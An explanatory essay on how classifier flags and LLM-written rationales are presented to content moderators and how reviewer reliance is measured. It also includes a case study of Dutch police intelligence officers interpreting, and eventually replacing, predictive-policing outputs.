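# Explaining classifier outputs to human reviewers: the interpretive role of technical staff and the evidence on LLM-written explanations

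## What reviewers are shown and what appropriate trust means

Content moderation means checking online posts against a service's rules, then leaving them up, limiting their reach or taking them down. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software, usually a classifier, screens them first. A classifier is a model that assigns content to a category such as "breaks the hate-speech rule", normally with a score. Some of the posts it flags go to a human reviewer, who decides what to do with them. On online platforms, reviewers are called moderators. AI developers run similar checks on their own models' outputs, and the people who judge those outputs are called raters.

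Reviewers rarely build the classifiers whose flags they review, and they often work far from the people who do. Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, in *Inside content moderation*, describe how large companies outsource much of the reviewing to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, while the algorithms and guidelines come mostly from the Global North. Someone has to tell these reviewers what a flag means and where the model fails. Increasingly, a large language model (LLM) writes a reason beside each flag. Whether reviewers like these reasons, whether the reasons are true of the model, and whether people decide better with them are separate questions that are often confused. Reviewers can like a reason that misdescribes the model and doesn't improve their decisions.

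### One post, from score to decision

Suppose a platform bans calls to exclude people because of their national origin but allows harsh opinions on immigration policy. A user comments under a news story about housing for refugees, "We're full. Send them back on the boat they came in on." The comment could plausibly be read as either a banned call for exclusion or an allowed opinion on policy.

The comment first gets a score. Older classifiers learn to score from thousands of posts that people have labelled. An LLM can work from the written policy instead. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt contains an instruction, the policy text, the content, and details such as the account's bio and recent posts. The goal is to estimate the probability, given that prompt, that the content violates the policy. Suppose the comment gets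 0.83.

A score of 0.83 means that 83 of every 100 comments with that score break the rule only if somebody has compared the scores with decided cases and found that they match. The score also doesn't measure how bad a comment is, so a death threat and a mild insult can both score 0.83.

The platform then applies a threshold, the score above which it flags a post, removes it or sends it to a person. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* sets the threshold on a validation set, a batch of posts with known answers, to reach a target for precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rule) or recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags), or to balance the harm of wrong flags against that of missed violations. A platform can use several thresholds, for example removing everything above 0.95 and sending anything between 0.70 and 0.95, including the comment about the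 boat, to a moderator. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) also describes one model that predicts whether content is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human review. A moderator who wonders why a post is in the queue may therefore need an explanation of the model's score or of the platform's policy for acting on it.

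Staffing can set the threshold too. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a system that ranks tweets by hate score and sends the top share to moderators. That share is the number of posts they can review divided by the number that arrive. Ten moderators who each read 60 posts an hour for seven hours can review 4,200 posts a day, with one reading per post. If a million posts arrive that day, they read only the top 0.42%. Whether a moderator sees a particular comment can therefore depend on how many other posts arrive that day.

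Then the post waits in a queue. Meta orders its queue by severity, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to violate the rules. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, posts that the technology can't classify with confidence go to people with the right language and subject knowledge. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes the queue used by Reddit's community moderators, which holds posts that users reported, posts that matched a community's own filter rules and posts that the platform's spam detection caught. No classifier flagged some of these items, so a moderator who treats every item as a model's prediction is mistaken about some of them.

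Finally, the moderator decides. It is less clear whether the decision is right than the arithmetic later on will suggest. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, points out that engineers train and test these systems using human judgements as the "ground truth", and that people disagree. Facebook has used a panel of three reviewers to check the work of its first-line moderators. Three trained people could easily split over the boat comment. Any measure of good reliance needs a correct answer to compare decisions with, and in moderation that answer is usually what some other group of people decided.

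The range of posts that people review is changing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, sets out a phased move to more advanced AI systems, with people still making the most complex and high-impact decisions. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays Meta employees' complaints to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance and that some teams have shrunk by half. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Neither the staff accounts nor the company's own tests settle the matter. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research towards industry guidance, so settled norms are still some way off.

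### What appears beside the post

The moderator who opens the boat comment might see any of the following, alone or in combination:

- a bare label: "Hate speech";
- a score: "Hate speech, 0.83";
- the rule invoked: "Calls for exclusion based on national origin";
- highlighted words, with "send them back" shaded because it pushed the score up;
- a structured explanation, which marks parts of the post and ties each to an element of the rule: "them" is the target (refugees), "send them back" is the type of abuse (a call for exclusion);
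- a rationale, meaning a free-text reason: "The comment demands the removal of refugees as a group and treats them as unwelcome because of where they come from";
- outside evidence, such as the news story itself, or a note that the phrase is a slogan of some movement.

These kinds of information give the moderator different things to check. A moderator can compare a structured explanation with the post and see whether it misidentifies who "them" refers to, but can't check a score of 0.83 by reading the post. Unlike the rest, outside evidence concerns the post and its context, so a moderator can use it without forming a view of the classifier. Meta does something similar when it gives reviewers background on words that can be used either as slurs or for self-empowerment.

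### Two ways an LLM comes to write the reason

Two rationales can look identical on the screen and have quite different origins.

In an LLM-as-a-judge setup, a large language model grades or classifies the content, often giving a written reason. The same model produces the verdict and the reason, and if it writes the reason first, the reason may shape the verdict. The reason could therefore be a true account of how the model reached the verdict, but checking whether it is requires separate tests.

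In the other arrangement, a classifier produces the label and a separate LLM then explains it. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) is an example, in which the task was to tell genuine reviews from deceptive ones. ChatGPT received each review with its label and an instruction to explain in under 50 words why the review was genuine or deceptive, depending on the label. It had no access to the workings of the model that made the prediction.

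The classifier might have given the boat comment a score of 0.83 mainly because the word "boat" appeared in many hateful posts in its training data. A second LLM, asked why the comment is hate speech, will write about exclusion and national origin. That is a good argument, but it has nothing to do with how the classifier produced the score. Given the opposite label, the LLM could write that the comment expresses a view on immigration policy. It can argue fluently for whichever label it receives, even a wrong one. If developers also gave it, for instance, a list of the words that affected the score, its explanation would contain some information about the classifier, but would be only as reliable as that list.

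An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. The second LLM's paragraph about national origin is plausible but, in the case just described, unfaithful.

How closely an explanation must match how the classifier reached its score depends on its purpose. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which small, fast models handle most posts, LLMs take the grey areas, and LLMs then summarise evidence and draft policy-based explanations for reviewers and for users who appeal. Huang argues that LLMs have less to offer moderation through accuracy than through separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions well, giving reviewers more context and helping users take part. He thinks people will never agree on the correct answer in hard cases, and that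 a decision's legitimacy depends on the quality of the reasons and the user's chance to take part. To make a decision legitimate in this sense, an explanation needs to argue well for it, and how the classifier reached its score hardly matters. A moderator who has yet to decide whether to overrule the label also needs the arguments against it.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Companies that want to know whether explanations work tend to ask reviewers if they trust the system. The standard argument that this isn't enough comes from research on autopilots and factory controls, which distinguishes trust from reliance. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Beliefs shape attitudes,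 which shape intentions, but whether people act on those intentions also depends on workload, self-confidence and time. For example, a moderator who has one minute per post may accept flags she doubts because checking each one takes three minutes.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Their remedy starts with calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They add that trust can be more or less specific. A moderator might trust a classifier on slurs and distrust it on sarcasm, which is more useful than trusting it moderately on everything.

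Recent measurements also show this gap between attitude and behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers on a trust scale correlated only moderately with how far they followed the AI's advice (r = .425), accounting for less than 20% of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report lower trust. As one participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People who used the AI's explanations tended to report higher trust. These are correlations, so the explanations may not have caused the higher trust. Still, a team that chooses a design by its trust scores would risk favouring the one that people check least.

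The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Reviewers over-rely when they accept wrong output that they would have rejected unaided, and under-rely when they reject or ignore correct output.

### Measuring reliance with two ratios

The phrase "would have rejected unaided" creates a problem of measurement. If a moderator sees the flag and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether the flag persuaded her or merely matched what she already thought. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this by asking for two decisions. The person judges the case alone, then sees the AI's advice, then judges again. They set aside the cases where the first judgement and the advice agree, since those reveal nothing about reliance. From the rest they compute two ratios:

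**Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right in which the person switched to the right answer.

**Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice would score 1 on both. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Reporting the two scores separately makes it possible to distinguish better judgement from a greater tendency to follow the AI.

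Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people recruited online, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's label. The others also saw highlighted words, computed with LIME, a common technique for estimating how much each word pushed a prediction one way or the other. Relative AI reliance rose from 29.59% to 38.87% with the highlights, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.87% to 69.45%, which could easily be chance. So the highlights seem to have helped people accept correct advice they would otherwise have ignored, without clearly making them more likely to accept wrong advice. Average trust on a seven-point scale was nearly the same without highlights (4.45) as with them (4.40), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect.

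The experiment's results may not carry over directly to a moderation queue, because participants saw far more wrong advice than such a classifier would normally give. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Participants also did not reach complementary performance, in which human and model together do better than either alone. With highlights, their accuracy rose from 53.85% before the advice to 56.30% after it, which was not reliably better than people by themselves.

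Other forms of explanation can move the ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-only explanations, and lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. People thus became better at taking good advice but worse at resisting bad advice. This pattern is worrying, although the intervals were wide (1.0% to 24.6% for the drop in self-reliance).

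### How accuracy can rise while reviewers catch fewer errors

Moderators in a live queue do not usually record a judgement before they see the flag, so a platform cannot calculate the two ratios from its ordinary logs. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, study this more common situation, in which people see the case and the advice together. They add that recording a first judgement has a drawback, since people may cling to it. Without one, a platform can still count how many right and wrong labels people accept. The paper's central warning is that accuracy can improve simply because people accept more labels, right and wrong alike.

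Suppose that a classifier is right on 80 of 100 posts, and that reviewers handle those posts once without explanations and once with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 6 |
| Correct final decisions | 68 + 12 = 80 | 76 + 6 = 82 |

With the explanations, accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, which would look like a modest success on a dashboard, but the reviewers catch half as many of the classifier's errors. They make eight more correct decisions because they overrule fewer right labels, and six fewer because they overrule fewer wrong ones. Before, they accepted 85% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 45 points. Now they accept 95% and 70%, a gap of 25 points, so they are worse at telling right labels from wrong ones.

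Comparing the reviewers with the classifier alone is even more misleading. Accepting every label would give 80% accuracy, which the reviewers match without explanations and beat by two points with them, so they appear to add something only when they have explanations. Schoeffer and colleagues propose an index of reliance quality that locates the reviewers' accuracy between the worst and best possible for the number of labels they accept. That range is 56% to 96% for the 76 acceptances without explanations, and 70% to 90% for the 90 acceptances with them. The reviewers land 60% of the way up both ranges, so by this index the explanations changed how much they relied on the classifier but not the quality of their reliance.

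Whether explanations are worth showing depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the classifier flagged all 100 posts as violations, wrongly overruling a label leaves a violating post up, and wrongly accepting one takes a harmless post down. With explanations, 4 violating posts stay up instead of 12, but 14 harmless posts come down instead of 8. Explanations therefore prevent eight missed violations and add six wrongful removals, so a platform that considers a wrongful removal more than 1.33 times as bad as a missed violation should prefer to leave them out, even though accuracy is lower without them. If reviewers are there mainly to catch the classifier's mistakes, they also do that poorly with explanations, catching 6 of the 20 wrong labels instead of 12.

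The numbers in the table are invented and rather stark, but a similar, milder pattern appears in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. They did not improve error-catching. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a drop too small to count as a loss. The explanations' effect on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against reading the gain in appropriate reliance as better discrimination between the two.

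### The interpretive function

A moderator who catches 12 errors rather than 6 has presumably learned something about where the classifier goes wrong. The interpretive function is the work of explaining a model's outputs and limitations in terms a reviewer can act on. It can be done by engineers, who know the training data and the thresholds, by analysts who study the errors, or by trainers who turn the analysts' findings into practice cases. For the boat comment, an engineer could explain that a score of 0.83 falls in the band sent to human reviewers because the model is unreliable there. An analyst might have noticed that the model confuses talk about immigration policy with attacks on immigrants. A trainer would turn that into an instruction to find out who "them" refers to before accepting the flag.

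Interface text also interprets model outputs, often without anyone having thought of it as interpretation. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) evaluates a queue that helps Reddit moderators find good contributions, using a model that predicts how a community will receive a comment. The interface presented low predictions to every moderator as labels such as "Highly undesirable". The paper counts this as a limitation of the design, because a moderator may read the label as a verdict on the comment's quality or appropriateness, which the model does not support.

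The newest option is to have a second LLM explain the classifier's labels. It can write an explanation for every post at very little cost, which no engineer or trainer could do. But a moderator can ask an analyst how well the classifier handles irony or Swahili, and the analyst can answer from many past errors. An LLM that sees only one post and its label can't do this unless someone gives it a record of those errors, so a moderator could read a thousand of its explanations without learning that the classifier fails on irony.

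## Dutch police intelligence officers: people employed to interpret predictions

From 2013 the Dutch police used software to predict where and when burglaries and other common crimes would happen, and they gave back-office staff called intelligence officers the job of explaining the predictions to police managers. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) follows one group of these officers for 31 months and calls people in this role algorithmic brokers. By the end of the study, the officers were mostly giving managers their own judgements instead of the predictions, and the managers hadn't noticed.

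The details come from Waardenburg's thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), which includes the study as a chapter. Between October 2016 and April 2019 she spent 565 hours observing an intelligence department of about 15 people in a large city. She also attended 47 management meetings and 123 briefings, and learned the work well enough to show new recruits how to use the software. The 33 formal interviews were with eight intelligence officers, seven data scientists, 13 police managers and five police officers. The software was already in use when she arrived, so the account of its first months relies partly on documents and people's memories.

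### A map of coloured squares

The police's own data scientists built the software, which was called the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). It divided the country into squares of 125 metres by 125 metres. For each square, the data scientists assembled three years of data, with one line for every two weeks. Each line held 47 predictive variables. Nineteen described the population, such as the number of one-parent households and the average house price, and 28 described crime, such as the time since the last burglary. The line also recorded whether the crime in question had happened in those two weeks.

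The data scientists then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. Thresholds determined whether a square appeared on the map and how dark its colour was. The system repeated the process every week with new data. Like a moderation classifier, CAS produced a score and applied a threshold, but it classified places and times instead of posts.

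Intelligence officers saw only the result of this process. They chose a crime type and a four-hour block, then saw a map with some squares coloured. The map did not show which variables had produced the colours.

The intelligence officers seemed unlikely candidates for a technical job. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, describes how they had previously looked things up in police databases and handed over the results without comment. Their department was known as a refuge for police officers with bad backs. But they knew the databases, and when the police academy evaluated a trial of CAS, it noticed that they had become important because they could operate the system.

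In *Predictive policing*, their evaluation of the national pilot, Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst argue that however good a prediction is, the result depends on what people do with it. They propose that intelligence officers do three things with each prediction: *actualise* it by adjusting it to local changes, such as the arrest of a burglar; *interpret* it by adding information, such as the methods that burglars in the area used most; and *explain* it by finding out why the system predicted a crime there.

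The data scientists liked the plan and assumed it would require only access to police databases. One of them said that intelligence officers did not need to interpret the model's parameters: "they just get the maps."

### Passing on the whole list

At first the officers worked as what Waardenburg calls messengers. Managers never really looked at the map and wanted a weekly overview instead. To produce one, an officer had to select each of the week's 42 four-hour blocks from a drop-down menu for each of four crime types, 168 selections in all. Whenever a coloured square appeared, the officer typed the crime, day, time and neighbourhood into a Word document. Doing this well took a day or two.

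The officers listed everything because they were afraid of leaving out a prediction that came true. But the managers found the lists too long and could see no reasons in them. Rudy, a police manager (all names in the study are pseudonyms), said he and his colleagues were quick to ignore predictions that were too broad.

Each group seems to have thought somebody else had the explanation. One intelligence officer assumed the managers probably knew what was behind the predictions, while the managers were waiting for the officers to tell them. Dennis, the lead developer of CAS, thought the officers could work it out from local knowledge. For example, drug users might be behind the burglaries, or the houses might have bad locks.

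### Learning police work, but not the model

The officers then set out to become interpreters, which meant learning about both CAS and police work. They asked the data scientists for a tool to show how CAS arrived at a prediction. The data scientists replied that the algorithm couldn't easily show this, and that its mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning. They provided the list of variables, but it didn't show which ones mattered for a particular square. Wendy, an intelligence officer, said that "even if it's only a top three, that's already something."

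Her colleague Fred wanted this for a practical reason. If CAS had coloured a square because of many past burglaries, he could advise the police to patrol there, but if the reason was that the residents were wealthy, he would suggest warning them to improve their locks. He couldn't tell from the colour which action was appropriate.

With no help from the model, the officers turned to the police data to find out why CAS predicted so many burglaries in the morning. People who had been out all day reported a time range for the burglary, such as 08:00 to 18:00, and the officers concluded that CAS used only the start. If they were right, CAS counted a burglary at 15:00 as one at 08:00. They suggested a different method, but the data scientists answered that their own was the only scientifically proven one. When another officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in a place where cars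 weren't allowed, Dennis replied that it was a parking area.

The intelligence officers had more success with the police. They printed out predictions, sat down with police officers and asked what kind of houses, locks and street lighting the area had. They also learned that managers wanted short, concrete advice, preferably with suspects. So they cut the weekly document from an average of 28 time blocks and 56 locations to five time blocks and two locations. They added details such as "mainly student houses", a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, or people who had committed crimes in the area before.

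Some of these edits changed the predictions considerably. For example, the officers deleted burglary predictions for places with no burglaries the week before. CAS already took recent burglaries into account, along with dozens of other variables, so this rule let one variable override all the others. It also removed the predictions most likely to give the police new information, since they already knew where the previous week's burglaries had been.

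Other choices had nothing to do with risk. In November 2017 Louisa, an intelligence officer, had to choose between two hotspots that often appeared and two that had never appeared before. She and a colleague picked the new ones because police officers would get bored with the same places.

The added details also looked like explanations. An officer might write "outdated locks" beside a burglary prediction. That reason is plausible and could be useful to a patrol, but the officer had no way of knowing whether it was faithful, that is, whether anything related to locks had affected the score. The officers were in much the same position as an LLM that receives a classifier's label and has to say why the label is correct.

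Yet police officers gave the intelligence officers' additions the same authority as the algorithm's predictions. Waardenburg and colleagues found in 2018 that the intelligence officers' work had, paradoxically, strengthened police officers' belief that algorithms knew better than they did. One police officer said that with so many variables the machine "must really be a monster!" In June 2018 Louisa added a suspect to a briefing slide about a predicted increase in public nuisance. Several police officers objected that the man was a far more serious criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. Their commander answered that the information came from the intelligence department, so there was surely a reasonable link, and the discussion ended.

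Managers were delighted, and set aside about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings for intelligence officers to present advice. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, which won the station a national award. The managers gave the algorithm much of the credit, with little reason. Burglaries were falling across the Netherlands anyway, and Website voor de politie's *Predictive policing in Nederland en Duitsland* reports that in the Dutch pilot of 2015–16, burglaries in the four participating areas didn't fall significantly more than nationally.

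### Replacing the predictions

In the last role, which Waardenburg calls curator, the officers stopped translating CAS and began to replace it. Their department head encouraged this, telling them that human intelligence was by definition smarter than algorithmic systems. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool that stored police reports and let officers label and search them. It calculated when past crimes had happened by taking a weighted average of the reported time ranges. It made no predictions, but the officers could check its calculations.

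An example in the thesis compares the two systems' times for three types of crime. Only two of the 12 time windows from the officers' tool overlapped with a window that CAS predicted. For car theft, CAS predicted the hours after midnight on every day except Monday, while the officers' tool had windows from Monday to Wednesday, mostly in the daytime or evening, and none from Thursday onwards. The example shows that replacing one system with the other could send patrols out at quite different times, but not how often the two disagreed.

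The officers still consulted CAS, but in a way that could hardly change their minds. Wendy said they would first see a problem and then check it against CAS, and if its predictions matched, this supported their judgement. She said they no longer needed CAS that much.

The managers did not know about this. The officers now presented a single slide with a short recommendation, such as testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights at certain locations. They had stopped giving sources because managers looked at their phones during explanations and followed the advice anyway. The head of the department thought managers needed a clear recommendation and shouldn't have to hear which tools it was based on. An email from the managers still described sending a specialised team to an area as a decision based on burglary predictions.

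This means the people who make the decisions can't rely on the model appropriately, because they don't know what it predicted. The managers thought they were relying on an algorithm, but they were relying on Wendy and her colleagues, who may have been better or worse than CAS.

The same thing could happen in moderation without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose an analyst notices that a hate-speech classifier often flags harmless football chants, and tells moderators to ignore flags on football posts. That may be good advice until an abusive chant spreads. If moderators have stopped checking those flags and reporting the wrong ones, nobody will notice the change. Waardenburg recommends setting clear limits on interpreters' work and monitoring it closely. For monitoring to work, the organisation would have to keep the original prediction next to the interpreter's version and record what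 the interpreter changed and where each added fact came from.

### Was the model really unknowable?

The study's explanation for this starts from research on knowledge brokers, people who carry knowledge between groups that don't understand each other. A broker has to take an idea out of its original setting without losing what matters, then fit it to the new setting, and both steps require knowledge of both sides. An example in the thesis is the opening line of Camus's *L'Étranger*, "Aujourd'hui, maman est morte". The usual English version, "Mother died today", is too formal for "maman", and it moves "today" to the end although Camus, for whom time was central, put it first. A translator needs to know both French and Camus to notice these problems.

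According to Waardenburg and colleagues, the intelligence officers could learn police work but could never learn how the model worked, because machine learning is opaque. Nobody could overcome this barrier, so the officers substituted their own judgement. The thesis makes the stronger claim that such brokers by definition cannot understand how the algorithm generates its knowledge. It adds that the amount of data and the number of predictions made CAS's reasoning opaque in practice, even to the data scientists.

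That is hard to accept for a logistic regression, which is one of the easier models to interpret. Each variable contributes its value multiplied by its coefficient, the weight the model learned for it. The model adds these contributions to a constant to get a total, *t*, and turns the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−t). Comparing the contributions for two squares shows why one scores higher than the other.

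Suppose a model has only three variables. All the numbers here are invented. To make the contributions easy to read, the table compares the square with a typical one. Each contribution is the variable's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two squares' values.

| | Coefficient | Typical square | Square A | Square B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries in the last two weeks | +0.5 per burglary | 0 | 4 (adds 2.0) | 1 (adds 0.5) |
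| Days since the last burglary | −0.02 per day | 30 | 5 (adds 0.5) | 5 (adds 0.5) |
| Average house price | +0.5 per €100,000 | €300,000 | €200,000 (subtracts 0.5) | €500,000 (adds 1.0) |
| Difference from the typical square | | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

If the typical square has a total of −1.6, its probability of a burglary is about 17%. Squares A and B both have a total of 0.4, or about 60%, so they would have the same colour on the map. But A is dark mainly because of recent burglaries, and B mainly because of expensive houses. Fred needed this distinction to choose between sending a patrol and warning residents about their locks. With 47 variables, a computer would do 47 multiplications for each square and sort the results, and the first three would be Wendy's top three.

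The real list would be messier because some of the variables overlap, such as the number of recent burglaries and the time since the last one, and a regression can divide the weight between them rather arbitrarily. An officer might see one at the top of the list one week and the other the next, although little had changed in the area. Grouping the variables under headings such as "recent crime" and "population" would reduce this problem, and would also have shown Fred which of the two a prediction was mainly based on, as he had requested.

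However, a list of contributions could not show what causes burglaries. The evaluators wanted officers to *explain* predictions, and "Why is there a burglary prediction here?" can be a question about CAS or about burglars. The coefficients answer the question about CAS, but they can't show whether burglars choose expensive houses for the contents, because the streets are quiet, or for a reason unrelated to price. That takes local knowledge, which the officers had. They could suggest a cause, such as a broken lock on a back gate, but without access to the contributions they couldn't add that CAS had coloured the square mainly because of recent burglaries.

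Much of the opacity therefore seems to have come from the tool and the organisation. The map left out the contributions. The question about burglary times concerned a choice the data scientists had made when preparing the data, and they could have answered it in a sentence. But they worked in a different building and dealt with intelligence officers only through occasional emails and about two meetings a year. They had other projects and believed the officers didn't need technical knowledge. Unlike some engineers in companies, they were not employed to explain the model to its users.

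Waardenburg's own experience also suggests that someone new to AI could learn about the system from the data scientists. In the preface to her thesis she writes that she knew nothing about AI when she began. Eventually she phoned one of the police data scientists and questioned him about the system, including its technical details. She also co-wrote an article for police readers with Doeleman, Melchers and colleagues, *3 misverstanden over predictive policing*, which explains that an algorithm may find no pattern because there is too little data or because a type of crime has no pattern. Intelligence officers could have used this kind of general warning even without an explanation for each square.

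CAS later became much simpler, and would have been easy to explain to a manager. The entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes a version with only two kinds of indicator: the number of crimes of a given type in or around a square over 12 weeks, and the number of known suspects living nearby.

A better display might not have kept the officers from becoming curators, though, because the missing top three was only one of several things that led them to prefer their own judgement. Managers rewarded short advice and showed no interest in reasons, the head of the department thought people were smarter than algorithms, and the officers enjoyed being included in decisions after years in the back office.

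### Nobody measured the decisions

The close observation comes from one station. At regional and national gatherings, Waardenburg heard intelligence officers from elsewhere also argue for replacing predictions, so the station was probably not atypical. However, she didn't watch those officers at work. The police are also unusually hierarchical, and managers who like brief instructions may be easier to influence than a moderator who has to defend a decision on appeal.

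The larger gap is that the study doesn't measure decision quality. It documents who influenced whom, but not whether patrols went to better places when officers passed on CAS's predictions, edited them or replaced them. The police don't seem to have found out either. They phased CAS out from 1 December 2025. In El Abassi and Van Weel (2026), *Vragen van het lid El Abassi*, a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the justice minister says that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear, and that fixing its shortcomings would have taken more effort than the benefits justified. The minister also mentions a complaint by Amnesty International that it was unclear how CAS arrived at its predictions.

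Measuring this would have been difficult for the police. They could have saved each week's CAS predictions and the officers' recommendations and compared both with reported crimes. But a patrol that scares off a burglar makes a correct prediction look wrong, so for a fair comparison they would also have had to leave some of the predicted squares, chosen at random, without extra patrols. Moderation is easier to study in this respect because a post stays the same whatever the moderator decides, and other people can judge it again without seeing the flag or the explanation.

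## How engineers in companies explain models to colleagues

Engineers in companies often have more reason than the Dutch police's data scientists to explain their models, because colleagues may refuse to use a model they don't trust. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 people at 20 companies about how they explain models. Seventeen were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and they worked in fields such as banking, healthcare and social media. The researchers started with people they knew and asked them to suggest others. The interviews lasted 52 minutes on average.

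The study divides the people around a model into three groups. Builders design, train and install it. Breakers, such as doctors, business analysts, product managers and auditors, know the subject and look for faults in the model. Consumers use the output to make decisions. One person can belong to several groups. On a platform, the engineers who train a hate-speech classifier would be builders, policy specialists would be breakers, and moderators would be consumers.

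### Comparing ideas of how the model works

Hong and colleagues' interviewees described interpretability as more social than researchers usually treat it. Builders, breakers and consumers each had their own idea of the problem and the model, and much of the work was comparing these ideas to find where they differed. Researchers usually consider one person and one model, and call the model interpretable if the person's idea of how it behaves matches how it really behaves.

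Explanation began before there was a model. A data scientist in finance would ask business staff to describe in their own words what drove the outcome, then go through the available variables with them. Later, model builders and breakers put together test cases and agreed in advance how the model should behave on each. When it behaved differently, they had to work out whether the model or the person was wrong. One consultant called his clients' mistaken expectations "superstition".

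Teams could sometimes guarantee that a model would behave as people expected. The head of machine learning at an internet company described building constraints into a model so that a higher grade average or law-school admission test score would never count against someone. People could rely on that without understanding anything else about the model. Good guarantees are harder to think of for hate speech. A rule that adding a slur never lowers the hate-speech score would be bad for a community whose members use the slur about themselves, and an engineer might only learn this from a moderator who knows the community.

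The interviewees also learned that a correct explanation could be useless. A data scientist in healthcare said that a list of the ten most influential variables didn't help doctors who couldn't act on those variables. It took several discussions to find out that the doctors had five things they always looked at, and wanted the prediction to come with those. Other builders spoke of a "curse of knowledge", meaning they couldn't easily tell what their colleagues didn't know. The consultant found that people responded far better to anecdotes and examples than to mathematics.

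These conversations sometimes improved the model, for instance when a colleague noticed that a variable had been coded incorrectly. But builders also wanted to persuade. The data scientist in finance said that once the legal and audit teams trusted him, he had more freedom in the kinds of models he could use. A few interviewees implied that including an explanation reassured people regardless of its content. Hong and colleagues didn't measure whether the trust was deserved or whether anyone made better decisions. They also spoke mostly to the people who do the explaining, who may remember a meeting as a success even when the loan officer they were talking to understood very little.

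### Most explanations stay with the engineers

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations to find out who receives the output of explanation tools. About 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use such tools and described what they would want from them. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used them. Most of the organisations in this larger group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in explanations than most.

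The most common tools calculated feature importance, which is how much each part of the input, such as a word, contributed to the output. Engineers were the main users and used the tools to check and debug their models. Five of the eight uses the paper lists served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators.

Engineers benefit most from explanations because they can act on them by changing the model. One company built a detector for raised cheeks and discovered that the model was responding to the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer who learns this can change the training data, while someone who only receives the detector's output can't do much except trust it less.

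Interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations more widely. Some explanations took too long to compute, and some could reveal private information about the training data. Explanations often conflicted with what subject experts thought, so some organisations had experts check them before anyone else saw them.

That check can backfire. Suppose again that "We're full. Send them back on the boat they came in on" scored 0.83 mainly because of the word "boat". A tool that highlights "boat" gives a faithful explanation, but an expert on hate speech may reject it as silly. If staff show moderators only the explanations that look sensible, the moderators won't learn that the classifier reacts to the word "boat". The expert should report the strange highlight to an engineer, who can find out whether the classifier or the explanation tool is at fault. The tool may be, since the data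 scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that LIME, the word-highlighting technique from the hotel-review experiment, gave him very different results from one run to the next.

The content moderators in Bhatt and colleagues' list used a classifier that flagged malicious reviews. An organisation that helped financial institutions explain their models could highlight the word that contributed most to a flag. It evaluated these explanations by completeness, which roughly means that the shares given to the words add up to the model's output. An explanation can pass this test without helping moderators make better decisions. The paper doesn't describe how the moderators used the highlights, or whether anyone told them what the highlighting meant.

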